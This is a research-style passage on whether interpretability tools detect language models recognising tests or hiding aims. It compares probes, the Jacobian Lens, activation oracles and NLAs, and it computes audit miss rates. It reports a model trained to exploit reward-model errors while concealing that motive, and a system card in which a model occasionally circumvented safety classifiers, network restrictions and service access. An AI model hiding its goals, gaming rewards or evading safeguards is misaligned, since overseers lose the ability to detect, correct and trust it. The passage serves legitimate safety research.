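Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes on six open models could separate benchmark prompts from real conversations, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. The probes could be responding to the format of benchmark questions. Their scores also correlated only weakly with whether a model mentioned a test. The highest correlation was 0.188, for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.134 for a random direction. Only about 5 per cent of that model's responses showed any sign of awareness, so even a perfect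 ranking would give a correlation of only about 0.39. The weak result can't show whether the probes detected recognition that the model didn't state or something else.

Models with planted behaviours supply better labels. Donnelly and colleagues used their § symbol to test three kinds of detector on activations from before the symbol appeared. The first was a set of linear probes. The second, the Jacobian Lens, resembles the logit lens but approximates the effect of the remaining layers. The third, an activation oracle, is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The table gives AUROCs for the best version of each, measured just before the model starts reasoning.

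| Detector | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

None of the methods was reliable, and even these figures overstate their performance, because the researchers used the same four sets of prompts to pick the best versions and to test them. The BBH results mean little because the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

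But the labels are also imperfect. The symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model remarked that a question was exam-like (correlation 0.42), but slightly less often where it remarked that the request was meant to evaluate it (−0.09). A detector could therefore be marked wrong for correctly detecting that the model recognised a safety test. Planting a behaviour gives researchers known answers, but they still have to check that they planted the intended one.

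### What a clean reading is worth

A detector may find nothing because nothing is there or because it missed something. The summary of the Mythos Preview system card treats the roughly 71 per cent of audit scenarios without internal signs of test recognition as a more reliable guide to the model's behaviour. That is reasonable only if the detector misses few cases. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the number that openly mentioned a test, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. Even for tokens right next to the mention, the NLA's explanations showed no sign of awareness of a test.

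Researchers can plant aims in models to estimate how often a method misses them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditor investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in reward models and to hide this motive. This training led the model to do odd things such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools.

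That is an improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. It also had an advantage that a real audit would lack, because the researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for the hidden motive. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about some of the model's odd preferences but not about the motive behind them.

Suppose investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim of this kind, and their method finds such an aim 15 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one audit that finds nothing, the probability falls only to 8.6 per cent (0.085/0.985). Ten such audits would reduce it to 2.1 per cent if their failures were independent. But if the method misses the aim because it reads the wrong layer, all ten audits will miss it for the same reason.

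Because of such limits, Anthropic argued in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would not be enough, and called for more realistic tests. Developers can also monitor real work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that when the company monitored its own use of the model, it found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task. The figure covers only attempts that the monitoring detected.
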